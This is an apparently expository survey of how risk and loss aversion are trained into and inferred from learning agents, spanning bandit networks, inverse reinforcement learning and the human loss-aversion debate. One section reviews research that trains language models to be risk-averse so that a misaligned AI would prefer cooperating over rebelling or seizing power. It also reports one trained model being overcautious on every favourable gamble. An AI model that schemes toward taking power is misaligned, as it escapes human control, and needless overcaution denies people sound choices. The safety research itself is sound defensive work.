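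They tested the rule on two-armed bandits, games in which a player repeatedly picks one of two options and learns their rewards only by trying them. Within each 20-round episode, one arm always gave the same reward, while the other gave Gaussian rewards with a variance of 0.5. The fixed reward and the risky arm's mean changed between episodes. The player was a recurrent network, which has a memory that carries information between rounds, and its inputs were its previous action and reward. Training on many such bandits, known as meta-training, teaches the network a strategy for learning about a new one within an episode.

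The five agents had β values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Across a grid of payoffs, their choices in the last round mostly shifted as intended. Risk-averse agents took the risky arm only if its mean was clearly higher than the certain payment, while risk-seeking agents took it even when its mean was somewhat lower. For a risky arm with a known mean, the formula gives a required premium of 0.25 when β = −1. The networks had to estimate the mean from a few draws, so even a perfectly trained one might not match that figure. The paper compares the agents' choice patterns and does not estimate β from them.

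The agent with β = 0 was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to random actions taken for exploration during training, but they did not test the explanation. Learning from experience could also produce this risk aversion. After a few unlucky draws from the risky arm, an agent switches to the certain one and gets no more evidence about the risky arm. After lucky draws, it keeps choosing the risky arm, and further rewards correct its estimate. Underestimates of the risky arm therefore last longer than overestimates, so an agent that cares only about expected reward can end up choosing the certain arm too often. A small bias in the network's estimates can also decide every near-tie, because these agents always take the action with the higher estimated value.

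The two risk-averse agents also showed a large region of apparently random choice that depended only on the risky arm's payoff. Delétang and colleagues have no clear explanation. They suggest that risk-averse agents treat the environment as an adversary, against which random play can be best, but note that their agents pick actions deterministically. The logistic choice rule cannot capture a pattern that does not depend on the certain arm's payoff.

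### Urns with loaded draws

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) bias the random draws during training and leave the learning rule unchanged. When the agent picks an urn, the simulator draws several candidate outcomes and selects one with probability proportional to e^(β·V), where V is the agent's current estimate of that outcome's value. A negative β therefore favours bad outcomes. Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of green marbles worth +1 and red marbles worth −1. With β = −1 and many candidates, green comes up about 12% of the time instead of 50%, and the average reward is −0.76 instead of 0. An urn with marbles of only one colour keeps its value, because every candidate is the same.

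For small β, this is close to adding β times the variance to the mean. The bandit study's formula adds half as much, so the same β gives about twice the penalty here, even though many of the same researchers worked on both papers.

A network trained this way maximises expected reward in a world where the draws go against it. Its behaviour could be described as a dislike of variance or as pessimism about probabilities, and its choices between urns may not distinguish the two. Pessimism fits the training procedure better, but the procedure does not establish what the network computes. Grau-Moya and colleagues treat risk sensitivity as a product of the data an agent encounters rather than a fixed trait, so it could also differ between contexts.

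In the test, agents chose between an urn of ten white marbles, worth 0, and a risky urn with a mixture of white, green and red marbles. In one version they saw the full contents and chose once. For each value of β, five agents faced all 66 mixtures, each in 100 different orders, for a total of 33,000 choices. At β = −1 the agents took the white urn most of the time. At higher values they chose the risky urn more often, especially when its rewards varied a lot. Agents trained with β = 0 were again close to neutral, but not fully neutral. Unlucky early draws in the test cannot explain this, because the agents knew the contents. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect the randomness of gradient-based training or a known tendency of reinforcement learning to overestimate values.

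The other version hid the urns' contents and ran for 20 rounds. Agents with β at or below zero, including those trained to be risk-neutral, always began with the certain urn. This is sensible because one draw reveals everything about that urn. But an observer who recorded only opening choices would mistake the risk-neutral agents for extremely risk-averse ones. Average behaviour became fairly stable after about eight rounds.

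### How ambiguity aversion can pass for risk aversion

In these experiments, "risk" means uncertainty with known or learnable probabilities, as in roulette. When the probabilities are unknown, economists call the uncertainty "ambiguity". An ambiguity-averse agent avoids options it lacks information about, even if it is neutral towards known risks.

Suppose an agent can take a sure 0 or draw from a box of blue marbles, each of which might pay −1, 0 or +1. In the model that Grau-Moya and colleagues use, an ambiguity-averse agent holds several beliefs about the box and values it according to the worst one. If one belief is that every marble pays −1, the agent values the box at −1 and takes the sure 0. A risk-averse agent may instead hold a single belief that the three payoffs are equally likely, which gives the box a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/3. If this agent subtracts the variance from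 the mean, it values the box at about −0.67 and also takes the sure 0.

The paper compares the two kinds of agent on four pairs of boxes, and their choices differ on only one. In that pair, every payoff is known. One box gives 0 for certain, and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The risk-averse agent takes the certain 0, while the ambiguity-averse agent is indifferent because it is neutral towards risk.

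Without a pair like this, an observer can get the risk parameter badly wrong. The ambiguity-averse agent would accept a sure loss of up to 1 to avoid the blue box. An observer who assumed that the agent considered the three payoffs equally likely could explain this only with a penalty of 1.5 times the variance. The observer would then predict that the agent values an even chance of +1 or −1 at −1.5, but the agent actually values that gamble at 0.

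A test from the economist Daniel Ellsberg can reveal ambiguity aversion directly. One urn holds equal numbers of red and green marbles, and a second holds the two colours in unknown proportions. An agent chooses an urn for a bet on green and then for a bet on red. If it strictly prefers the known urn both times, no single belief can explain its choices, because it would have to think that the second urn was less than half green and also less than half red. Risk aversion cannot explain them either, since each bet offers the same prize or nothing and only the chance of winning differs.

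Repeated testing may also change the result. As an agent learns what a box contains, its competing beliefs converge and ambiguity becomes ordinary risk. If an observer had read its early refusals as risk aversion, their estimate of its risk parameter would then drift towards neutral.

To train attitudes to ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained 20 networks to value urns with white, green and red marbles. The networks agreed on the values of familiar urns but disagreed on urns with unfamiliar marbles, so their disagreement signalled novelty. A further network received a summary of their estimates and learned to choose from urns that could also contain blue marbles, worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 depending on the agent. The test replaced the blue marbles with yellow ones, which none of the networks had seen. As the number of yellow marbles rose, agents for which blue had been bad chose the certain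 urn more often, while those for which blue had been good chose it less often.

A similar contrast appeared in a grid world where agents collected marbles. Agents that had good experiences with novelty picked up more of the unfamiliar grey marbles. In both tasks, an observer who treated the new marbles as ordinary sources of variance would call one group risk-averse and the other risk-seeking, although neither group had trained on loaded draws.

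### Language models trained to a utility curve

Work on language models in 2026 is motivated by safety. Thornley and MacAskill argue in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that an AI with goals its developers did not intend would be less dangerous if it were risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. It would tend to prefer a likely, modest payment for cooperating over a small chance of successful rebellion.

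The training target is a utility curve with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(x) = −e^(−c·x), with c = 0.01 per dollar

The target agent's certainty equivalent is the F of the bandit experiments with β = −0.01. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the agent, so it would choose a sure $40 over the gamble, but not a sure $37. "Constant" means that the agent's existing wealth does not affect its choices. The curve has no separate loss-aversion parameter.

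Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, taught this attitude to Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with gambles whose prizes went no higher than $100. They then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each test item, the "Cooperate" option has the highest expected utility on the CARA curve, and a rival "Rebel" option has a higher expected value. Before training, the model chose Cooperate in about 2% of the astronomical-stakes items. The methods raised that rate by different amounts:

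| Method | What it does | Cooperate rate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to reproduce worked CARA answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to favour CARA answers over answers that maximise expected value | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adds a steering vector and leaves the weights unchanged | 39% |

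None of these methods rewards the model for the payoffs of its gambles, so they are not reinforcement learning on the gambles themselves. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. An earlier abstract of the paper reports that the effects transferred partially to GPU-hours, lives saved and a user's money. It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. The team also fine-tuned a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising the right reasoning is easier than producing the right choice, and the best-trained models still picked the risky option in about 30% of astronomical-stakes items. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attitude does not yet generalise consistently enough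 to be a reliable failsafe.

Even a perfect score at high stakes would not show that a model had learned the CARA utility curve. The curve is nearly flat for gains beyond a few hundred dollars, so many high-stakes choices depend mainly on the probability of the bad outcome. The same is true of one medium-stakes item, which offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise in both cases. CARA favours the first option, but so does minimising the chance of a loss, which requires no risk-aversion coefficient.

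Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the attitude as a character trait. They wrote twelve "constitutions", lists of first-person statements that describe a risk-averse agent and specify the CARA curve. The constitutions differed in how many worked examples they gave, whether they included a table of utilities, and whether they described an identity or gave a procedure. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with a constitution in its prompt. The student, which had no constitution in its prompt, answered 960 open-ended prompts about decisions under uncertainty, and training raised the probability of words to which the teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did. The update is a policy gradient, as in reinforcement learning, but it rewards agreement with the teacher rather than the outcome of a gamble. None of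 the training prompts used the main test format, a two-option menu with numerical probabilities.

Three other constitutions served as controls. One described a risk-neutral agent, one a risk-seeking agent, and one the caretaker of a small-town mineral collection. The control students scored in the same range as the risk-averse students on general capability tests, so the risk content does not seem to have caused any additional loss of ability.

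The two Gemma students, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, roughly matched their teachers on the standard menus, while the two Qwen students improved much less. Gemma's training transferred strongly to GPU-hours and less strongly to lives saved and a user's money. The weaker result for users' money is hard to call a failure because, under the constitutions, the model should apply its caution to its own resources and follow a user's risk preferences when handling the user's resources.

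Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the tests by placing the decision inside a longer task, requiring a tool call, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or asking the model to divide a budget. The best Qwen students made the CARA choice in 90% and 95% of these items, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the benchmark's low-stakes gambles. Among the Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well as the students or better. The comparison somewhat favours character training, since each student was the best of twelve on the standard menus, while each directly trained model came from a single run.

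A final set of 64 items tested whether the students had learned the right amount of caution. In each, the correct choice was a favourable gamble that an agent with c = 0.10 would refuse. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma student was overcautious on every one. This had not shown up on the standard menus because strong and moderate risk aversion often lead to the same choice. For example, agents with c = 0.01 and c = 0.10 both prefer a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If the sure amount is $20, the first agent takes the gamble, which is worth $38 to it, while the second takes the $20 because the gamble is worth only about $7 to it.

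The benchmark already had items meant to detect excessive caution, but wrong answers to them can be ambiguous. In the first item, a risk-neutral agent and an extremely risk-averse one both choose the wrong option, so the error alone does not show whether a model is too cautious or not cautious enough.

Training on risk attitude also increased the preference for immediate rewards in all four models, though nobody had trained for it. Power-seeking and wealth-seeking changed little or inconsistently.

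### Using a parameter outside its original setting

An observer who fits the wrong formula can get a different parameter at every level of stakes. Suppose a network has perfectly learned CARA with c = 0.01, and an observer assumes loss aversion with no curvature or probability weighting. The observer offers coin flips with a fixed loss, finds the smallest gain that the agent accepts, and divides the gain by the loss to get λ:

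| Possible loss | Smallest acceptable gain | Apparent λ |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $11.11 | 1.1 |
| $25 | $33.41 | 1.3 |
| $50 | $104.62 | 2.1 |
| $60 | $172.66 | 2.9 |
| $70 | None is large enough | No finite value |

With losses of a little over $50, the observer would estimate λ at 2.25, the familiar human value, even though the agent has no λ. Each estimate fits the flips that produced it but not flips at other stakes. The observer could detect the error by varying the stakes, because a true λ of this kind would keep the ratio constant.

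A coefficient of 0.01 per dollar can't be applied to GPU-hours or lives until someone decides how many dollars each is worth. A model could have a consistent risk attitude and still miss the target on a transfer test because it values the new resource differently. The bandit agents' β also depends on the scale of rewards, so if every reward doubles, β has to be halved to leave the choices unchanged.

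The offset at β = 0 suggests that an agent should be compared with others of the same design rather than with a theoretical zero. A slightly risk-averse result is weak evidence of a trained preference for safety if a network trained to be neutral gives the same result. Such reference networks are rarely available for a large language model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial substitute, a single language model trained to take the desired risk level as an input, so a user can change the setting without changing the network. The training is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but risk here means rare, severely harmful outputs, so controlling it does not imply any particular attitude to gambles.

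Averaging a model's risk attitude over many tests does not remove its dependence on the setting. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) advises that if a model switches between risk aversion and risk seeking across domains, its average should not be treated as sufficient for deployment in a new one. The same caution applies to a model that stays risk-averse or risk-seeking but to a different degree, as the overcautious Gemma student shows. For the safety proposal, the setting that matters most is one where a misaligned AI has a real chance to seize power, and nobody can safely test that. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors says he is not confident that risk aversion would generalise that far in a badly misaligned model, but he argues that it is one line of defence worth larger experiments.

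## Inferring risk parameters from an agent's behaviour

An observer who has never seen an agent's training code has to estimate its risk parameters from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) covers problems of this kind. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with observed behaviour in a known environment and searching for a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal.

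### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The search usually has no unique answer. Suppose every policy earns an extra 9 now and loses 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel and the agent's choices stay the same, so an observer cannot tell whether its reward function includes them.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate an earlier result that measures this freedom. It concerns agents that value some variety in their actions as well as reward. If π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, every reward function of the following form explains the policy perfectly:

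r(s, a) = τ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − d · E[ v(s′) ]

Here τ is the weight the agent puts on variety, d is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The function v can be any function of the state, which leaves one free parameter for each state.

A second agent with the same reward function, acting in a different environment or with a different discount factor, can remove most of this freedom, because one reward function must fit both policies. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test. With n states, the observer builds a matrix from the two agents' transition probabilities and discount factors. Its rank is 2n − 1 if and only if the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. The constant can't be determined, because adding the same number to every reward never changes these agents' choices.

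Some environments fail the test no matter how many agents the observer watches. This happens if part of the state, such as the weather or a stock index, changes in a way that depends only on its own previous value. A trading agent might receive a bonus whenever the index is high, regardless of the agent's actions. The bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, so the observer cannot infer the bonus from the agent's choices.

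Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume a risk-neutral agent, so any caution the agent shows ends up in the estimated reward. A loss-averse trader, for example, could equally be described as a risk-neutral one with larger losses, and an observer could not tell which description is right from any record of its choices. One solution is to treat the reward as known and estimate only the risk attitude. This is reasonable for an agent whose developers have published its reward function, but it rules out many others.

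### Fitting risk parameters by gradient descent

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, infer risk parameters from an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent learned by the rule of Shen and colleagues, which applies a curve u to prediction errors. The curve has separate exponents and multipliers for positive and negative errors. When the exponents are equal, the ratio of the two multipliers is λ. In one version, they shift the curve slightly so that its slope at zero stays finite.

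For any guess at the parameters, the algorithm first computes the Q-values that such an agent would end up with. It then converts them into action probabilities with the softmax rule, which extends the logistic choice rule to more than two options:

π(a | s) = e^(k·Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(k·Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and k is choice sensitivity. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this policy assigns to the observed actions, so minimising it favours parameters that make those actions likely.

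To improve the guess, the algorithm needs to know how the loss changes with each parameter θ. Let g(s, a) be the rate at which Q(s, a) changes as θ increases. The log-probability of an observed action then changes at the rate

k · [ g(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) · g(s, a′) ]

An increase in θ therefore makes an action more likely if it raises that action's Q-value by more than the average. The hard part is g, since every Q-value depends on the Q-values of later states. Q settles where the average of u over the prediction errors is zero. Differentiating that condition gives an equation for g:

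E[ ∂u/∂θ + u′ · ( d · g(s′, a*) − g(s, a) ) ] = 0

Here u′ is the slope of the curve at the prediction error, and a* is the best action in the next state. The equation resembles the Bellman equation and, like it, can be solved by repeated substitution. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the solution gives the correct gradient, except at isolated parameter values where the agent's best action changes.

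For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure loss of 3 and a coin flip that wins or loses 10. The observer assumes k = 1 and no curvature, and first guesses that λ = 2.25. The flip then has a Q-value of −3.85, as in the earlier example, and the sure loss has a Q-value of −3 for any λ. The softmax rule predicts that the agent will choose the flip 30% of the time, but the agent actually chooses it 40% of the time.

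A losing flip, which happens half the time, has a prediction error of −10 + 3.85 = −6.15, so the average of ∂u/∂λ is −3.08. The average slope of the curve is (1 + 2.25)/2 = 1.625. Dividing −3.08 by 1.625 gives g = −1.89 for the flip, while g is 0 for the sure loss. The gradient of the average log-probability is −1.89 × (0.40 − 0.30), or about −0.19. Because the gradient is negative, the algorithm lowers λ until it reaches 2.03, where the predicted rate is 40%. If the true sensitivity were 0.5, the same 40% would imply a λ of 2.23.

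### Good fits and recovered parameters

In Ratliff and Mazumdar's first experiment, simulated agents crossed a grid in which one final square paid +1 and another −1. An agent moved in its chosen direction 93% of the time and in each of the other seven directions 1% of the time. Different parameters produced five typical routes, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse. The algorithm received 1,000 runs from each agent. Because the loss function can have several local minima, the algorithm started from five random guesses and kept the best result.

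The measure of success was the total variation distance between the true policy and the fitted one, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of actions. Across the grid, this distance averaged between 0.015 and 0.047 for prospect-theory agents, and between 0.010 and 0.013 for the version with the finite slope. For agents with an exponential curve, which has a single risk coefficient, it averaged about 0.002 or less. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it took nearly four times as much data.

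These figures show that the fitted policy was close to the true one, which is a weaker result than recovering the parameters. Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the fitted curve matched the true curve only for the exponential agents. For the prospect-theory agents, complete recovery was impossible even in principle, because doubling both multipliers doubles u everywhere but leaves the average of u at zero for the same Q-values. The agent's choices are therefore identical, and at most the ratio of the multipliers can be recovered.

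The second experiment deliberately fitted the wrong formula. The true agent was loss-averse, cautious about gains and inclined to gamble with losses. An exponential curve cannot represent this combination because it bends the same way everywhere. The fitted exponential agent still had the same most likely route as the true agent. Its average distance was 0.054, against 0.015 for the prospect-theory fit, so the distances favour the right formula. But an observer who looked only at the route would have found the exponential explanation satisfactory, even though it includes no loss aversion.

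The other environment was a model of passengers deciding whether to take a ride or wait for a lower price. Ratliff and Mazumdar took travel times and price changes from ride-sharing data for Washington, D.C., but simulated the passengers. At each step, the price multiplier was 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2. The passenger's satisfaction with the ride fell over time, and a passenger who kept waiting eventually had to travel at the current price. The fitted policies were again close to the true ones.

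More loss-averse passengers in this model were more likely to take the ride, even though riding at a high price means accepting a certain loss. Waiting also has a downside, and the later ride may be worse. Whether a higher λ makes a choice more or less likely depends on what the alternative leads to, so an observer cannot infer λ from the choice without a model of the environment. The effect of risk aversion is less clear, because the paper's text states that more risk-averse passengers are more likely to ride, while one of its figure captions states the reverse.

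Both experiments tested the fitted agents in the environments that had produced the data. They also used agents that followed the assumed learning rule exactly. A trained network may follow a different rule, and the environment can make a risk-neutral agent look loss-averse. The algorithm would still return a value of λ in either case.

### What one environment leaves undetermined

Suppose an agent chooses a sure 40 over a coin flip for 100 or nothing. If its utility function is a power of the amount, any exponent up to about 0.76 explains the choice. An exponent of 0.5 gives the flip a certainty equivalent of 25, and an exponent of 0.7 gives it one of about 37. Repeating the question would not narrow the range if the agent always takes the option with the higher expected utility. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.7 requires a sure offer between 25 and 37. If the offer were 30, an agent with an exponent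 of 0.5 would take the money, while one with an exponent of 0.7 would flip the coin.

The observer learns even less without assuming a power function. The choice shows only that the utility of 40 is at least half the utility of 100. It gives no information about the utility of 10 or 70, except that more money is better.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for agents that make a series of decisions. The agent maximises the expected utility of its total reward. The observer knows the reward function and tries to infer the utility function U. Rewards are never negative, so the results concern the curvature of U and not λ.

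The agent's choices can therefore depend on what it has already earned, as they can with the CPT value of a whole episode. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a person chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, and many people would be more willing to gamble if they had just earned €1,000. Ratliff and Mazumdar's softmax agents can behave like this only if the state includes past earnings.

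An environment without chance provides no information about U. The agent simply picks the path with the highest total, whatever the curve looks like. Where chance does play a part, Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all utility functions that make the observed policy optimal the feasible set. They then ask whether any member of this set would do for practical purposes, and construct examples in which the answer is no:

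- Two utilities fit the observed behaviour equally well, but have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. A prediction about a new environment can therefore be completely wrong.
- A policy that is almost optimal for one utility is far from optimal for the other, so an imitator with the wrong utility may serve the original agent badly.
- The two utilities give the same policy very different values.

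These examples prove that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. The coin flip suggests that it is easy to run into, because the two exponents imply the same choice for an offer of 40 but different choices for an offer of 30.

Observing the agent in more environments shrinks the feasible set, because a utility function has to fit the agent's behaviour in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that only the true utility function remains if the observer sees every deterministic optimal policy for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities. (The result requires at least three states, two actions and two time steps.) Behaviour can therefore identify the utility function in principle, but the result requires infinitely many environments.

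The kind of environment matters as well as the number of environments. For example, an agent with a loss-aversion parameter λ, the same exponent a for gains and losses, and no probability weighting might accept only coin flips whose gain is more than twice the loss. This threshold implies that λ = 2^a, so λ is 2 if a is 1, about 1.84 if a is 0.88, and about 1.41 if a is 0.5. More flips between a gain and a loss cannot distinguish these cases, because the threshold is a ratio of two at any stakes. The agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble without losses would reveal a, and therefore λ. For a coin flip between 100 and nothing, it is 50, about 45, or 25 for the same three exponents.

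### Searching the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli offer two algorithms for observers with limited data. CATY-UL tests a utility function that the observer proposes. It uses that function to estimate the expected utility of the agent's policy and of the best possible policy. It accepts the function if the agent's total shortfall across all environments is below a chosen tolerance. For the agent that took the sure 40, a square-root utility gives no shortfall. A linear utility gives a shortfall of 20%, because the agent took 40 when a gamble worth 50 on average was available.

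TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour, starting from an arbitrary one. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current utility and compares the totals this policy reaches with those the agent reached. It lowers the utility of totals that the computed policy reaches too often and raises the utility of those it reaches too rarely. It then adjusts the curve so that more money is never worse and the slope stays within a limit. After many rounds, it returns the average of the curves. With enough data, this average is very likely to be almost compatible with the observed behaviour, but it need not be the agent's own utility.

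Lazzati and Metelli tried the methods on people by asking 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step game with four levels. At each step, a player could collect a fixed amount and stay at the same level, collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up, or collect double and take a one-in-five risk of moving down. The fixed amount rose from nothing at the lowest level to €500 at the top. Participants stated their choice for many combinations of level, step and money already earned. For 10 of the 15, the choice sometimes depended on the money earned, which supports using a utility function on the total. The sample is small, though, and the participants described their actions instead of playing for the amounts shown.

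The researchers then compared four utility functions by the shortfall each implied. Three were the same for everyone, and the fourth was based on each participant's answers to eight questions about what chance of getting €5,000 would be as good as a smaller guaranteed amount.

| Utility function | Average shortfall | Participant 4 | Participant 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% | 1% | 1% |
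| Linear (risk-neutral) | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| Personal, from the eight questions | 22% | 0% | 1% |

The square root fits best on average, but the choices of participants 4 and 11 are equally compatible with risk aversion, risk neutrality and risk seeking. Any statement about their risk attitude would therefore come from the observer's assumptions.

The last row shows that a risk attitude measured on single gambles was an unreliable guide to the same person's choices in a sequence. The square-root curve described 12 of the 15 participants better than the curve from their own answers did. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people may be unable to apply their attitude towards single gambles consistently over several steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this game.

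TRACTOR-UL also had trouble with a single environment, where its fitted curve depended on the starting curve. When the researchers ran it on participant 10 from three different starting curves, it returned curves of similar shape in different positions. A researcher who reports one fitted curve should therefore also report how far it moves when the search starts elsewhere.

### Choosing questions that separate the candidates

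An observer who can choose the agent's environment can pick an informative one. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) start with a finite list of possible risk attitudes and design each new question based on the previous answers. They have in mind automated financial advisers, which need to learn how much risk a client will accept.

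The attitudes on their list concern losses, and they include measures that average only the worst part of a distribution. Suppose candidate A scores an option by its average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes, and candidate B by its average loss over the worst 50%. One option has a 50% chance of losing 40, and the other has a 10% chance of losing 100. Under A, the options score 40 and 100, so the first is preferable. Under B, the first also scores 40, but the second scores only 20 because four-fifths of its worst half consists of outcomes with no loss. The second is therefore preferable under B, so the answer distinguishes the two candidates. If the chance of losing 100 were 30%, the second option would score 60 under B, and the first would be preferable under both candidates.

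Cheng and colleagues prove that a separating question exists for any two different candidates on the list, provided there are at least three possible outcomes and some technical conditions hold. With only two outcomes, every candidate prefers the option with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, so the answers cannot be used to infer risk attitude. The result also covers agents that make decisions indefinitely and have an unknown discount factor.

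After each answer, the method calculates each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one according to that candidate. A candidate's weight is proportional to e^(−c·R), where R is its total regret so far and c sets how quickly the method learns. If the agent picks the first option above, A's regret is 0 and B's is 20. With c = 0.1 and equal starting weights, A's share rises from 50% to about 88%. Cheng and colleagues prove that even with random questions, all the weight eventually moves to the true candidate.

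To learn faster, they look for questions on which each of two candidate attitudes leads to a choice with high regret under the other. They measure this by the product of the two regrets, which is 60 × 20 = 1,200 for A and B above. One version picks the question with the largest product for the two leading candidates, and another picks the question with the largest average product over all pairs. They report that, in simulations, designed questions identified the true attitude significantly faster than random ones.

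The same measure applies to the utility exponents of 0.5 and 0.7. If regret is the difference between an offer and the certainty equivalent of the coin flip, the best question is a sure offer of about 31, halfway between the two certainty equivalents of 25 and 37. At an offer of 26, the agent with the exponent of 0.5 would be nearly indifferent between the options, so even a small error in its choice could lead the observer to infer the wrong exponent.

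The guarantees assume that the true attitude is on the list and that the agent always answers optimally, but either assumption may not hold for a trained network. The weights always add up to 100%, so the method will favour some candidate even if all of them are wrong. For instance, an agent that caps its losses would get the label of whichever candidate its answers resembled most. Cheng and colleagues recognise the problem and expect that a well-built list will at least contain a close match. A direct check is to track the leading candidate's total regret as well as its weight. If the regret keeps rising, the true attitude is probably missing from the list.

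### How the choice of gambles changes human loss aversion

Researchers studying people have met a similar difficulty, which has led them to dispute whether λ is a stable trait. Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, asked people to accept or reject coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss. They varied the range of the amounts. When the largest gain was twice the largest loss, as was common in earlier research, they found the usual loss aversion. With equal ranges, the estimate of λ was close to 1. When losses had the wider range, it fell below 1, as if people cared more about gains than losses.

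Their explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen. Suppose the gains run from 12 to 40 in steps of 4 and the losses from 6 to 20 in steps of 2. A gain of 24 and a loss of 12 both rank fourth from the bottom. A person who treats equal ranks as equal in value is indifferent to a coin flip between them, and an observer who assumes linear utility concludes that λ is 2. The observer would infer a λ of 1 if the ranges were identical and 0.5 if they were swapped. A network that scales its inputs by the largest gain and the largest loss it has received would produce the same three values without weighting losses more heavily.

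André and de Langhe (2021) replied that the experiments do not show loss aversion disappearing. The groups had seen different sets of gambles, so differences in the estimates could come from the gambles rather than the people. The pattern vanished when André and de Langhe analysed only the gambles that all groups had seen. A fixed agent can produce different values of λ on different gambles, as the CARA agent did. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) answered that the range people experience affects which gambles they accept, but agreed that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion. Both sides accept that the choice of gambles can change λ, so they disagree more about people than about the parameter.

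The strongest evidence for a typical human value of λ comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer, 2024), which combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of about 1.96 (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10). Few features of the studies were strongly related to the size of the estimate, which is evidence against λ being mainly a product of the method. *Loss Aversion Is Not Robust* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2025) re-examined this evidence and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the average depends heavily on how studies construct and present their gambles. The narrow interval does not rule this out, because a bias shared by most studies would shift the mean without widening the interval.

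Other defenders of loss aversion accept that it varies but still consider it real. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) studied five samples totalling 17,720 people and found that loss aversion was weaker, but still present, among people with more knowledge and experience of the matter at hand. On this view, λ is like blood pressure, a real property of a person that changes with the circumstances. The comparison works only if the circumstances are part of the measurement, and a λ published without its set of gambles leaves them out.

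Researchers can test the effect of the range of gains and losses more cleanly in artificial agents than in people. They can make identical copies of an agent, give each copy gambles with a different range, and then offer all the copies the same gambles. If the copies respond differently to these, the earlier range has changed their choices. If they respond alike but fits to the earlier gambles give different values of λ, the difference comes from the fitted formula.

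## Risk-neutral agents that behave as if loss-averse

An observer who fits λ to an agent's behaviour usually treats each choice as a separate gamble. But when an agent makes a series of decisions, a loss can also reduce its later opportunities, and a bad first outcome can lead it to avoid an option permanently. Either effect can lead an agent trained only to maximise expected reward to turn down favourable gambles, and a formula containing λ may then describe its choices accurately.

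### An agent near a catastrophe

In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, from June 2026, Yujiao Chen studies an agent whose state S is a single number, such as a bank balance. If S falls to 0 or below, the agent enters a catastrophic state that it can never leave. Until then, it chooses at each step between a safe action, which changes S by a fixed amount s, and a risky one, which raises S by w with probability p and otherwise lowers it by l. The reward is the change in S, so a loss of 10 counts exactly as much as a gain of 10, and the agent uses the true probabilities. With discount factor d, the value function is

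V(S) = max { s + d·V(S + s), p·[w + d·V(S + w)] + (1 − p)·[−l + d·V(S − l)] }

At or below 0, V equals a fixed catastrophe value, which is zero or negative.

In one of Chen's examples, the agent gains on average whichever action it takes. The safe action adds 1, and the risky one has a 65% chance of adding 24 and a 35% chance of subtracting 30, for an average of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and the catastrophe value is −100. An agent that looked only at the next reward would always gamble. The optimal agent plays safe in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would reach it, and gambles everywhere else. In the state next to the catastrophe, playing safe until a single loss can no longer reach it is worth roughly 30, while gambling at once is worth about 4.

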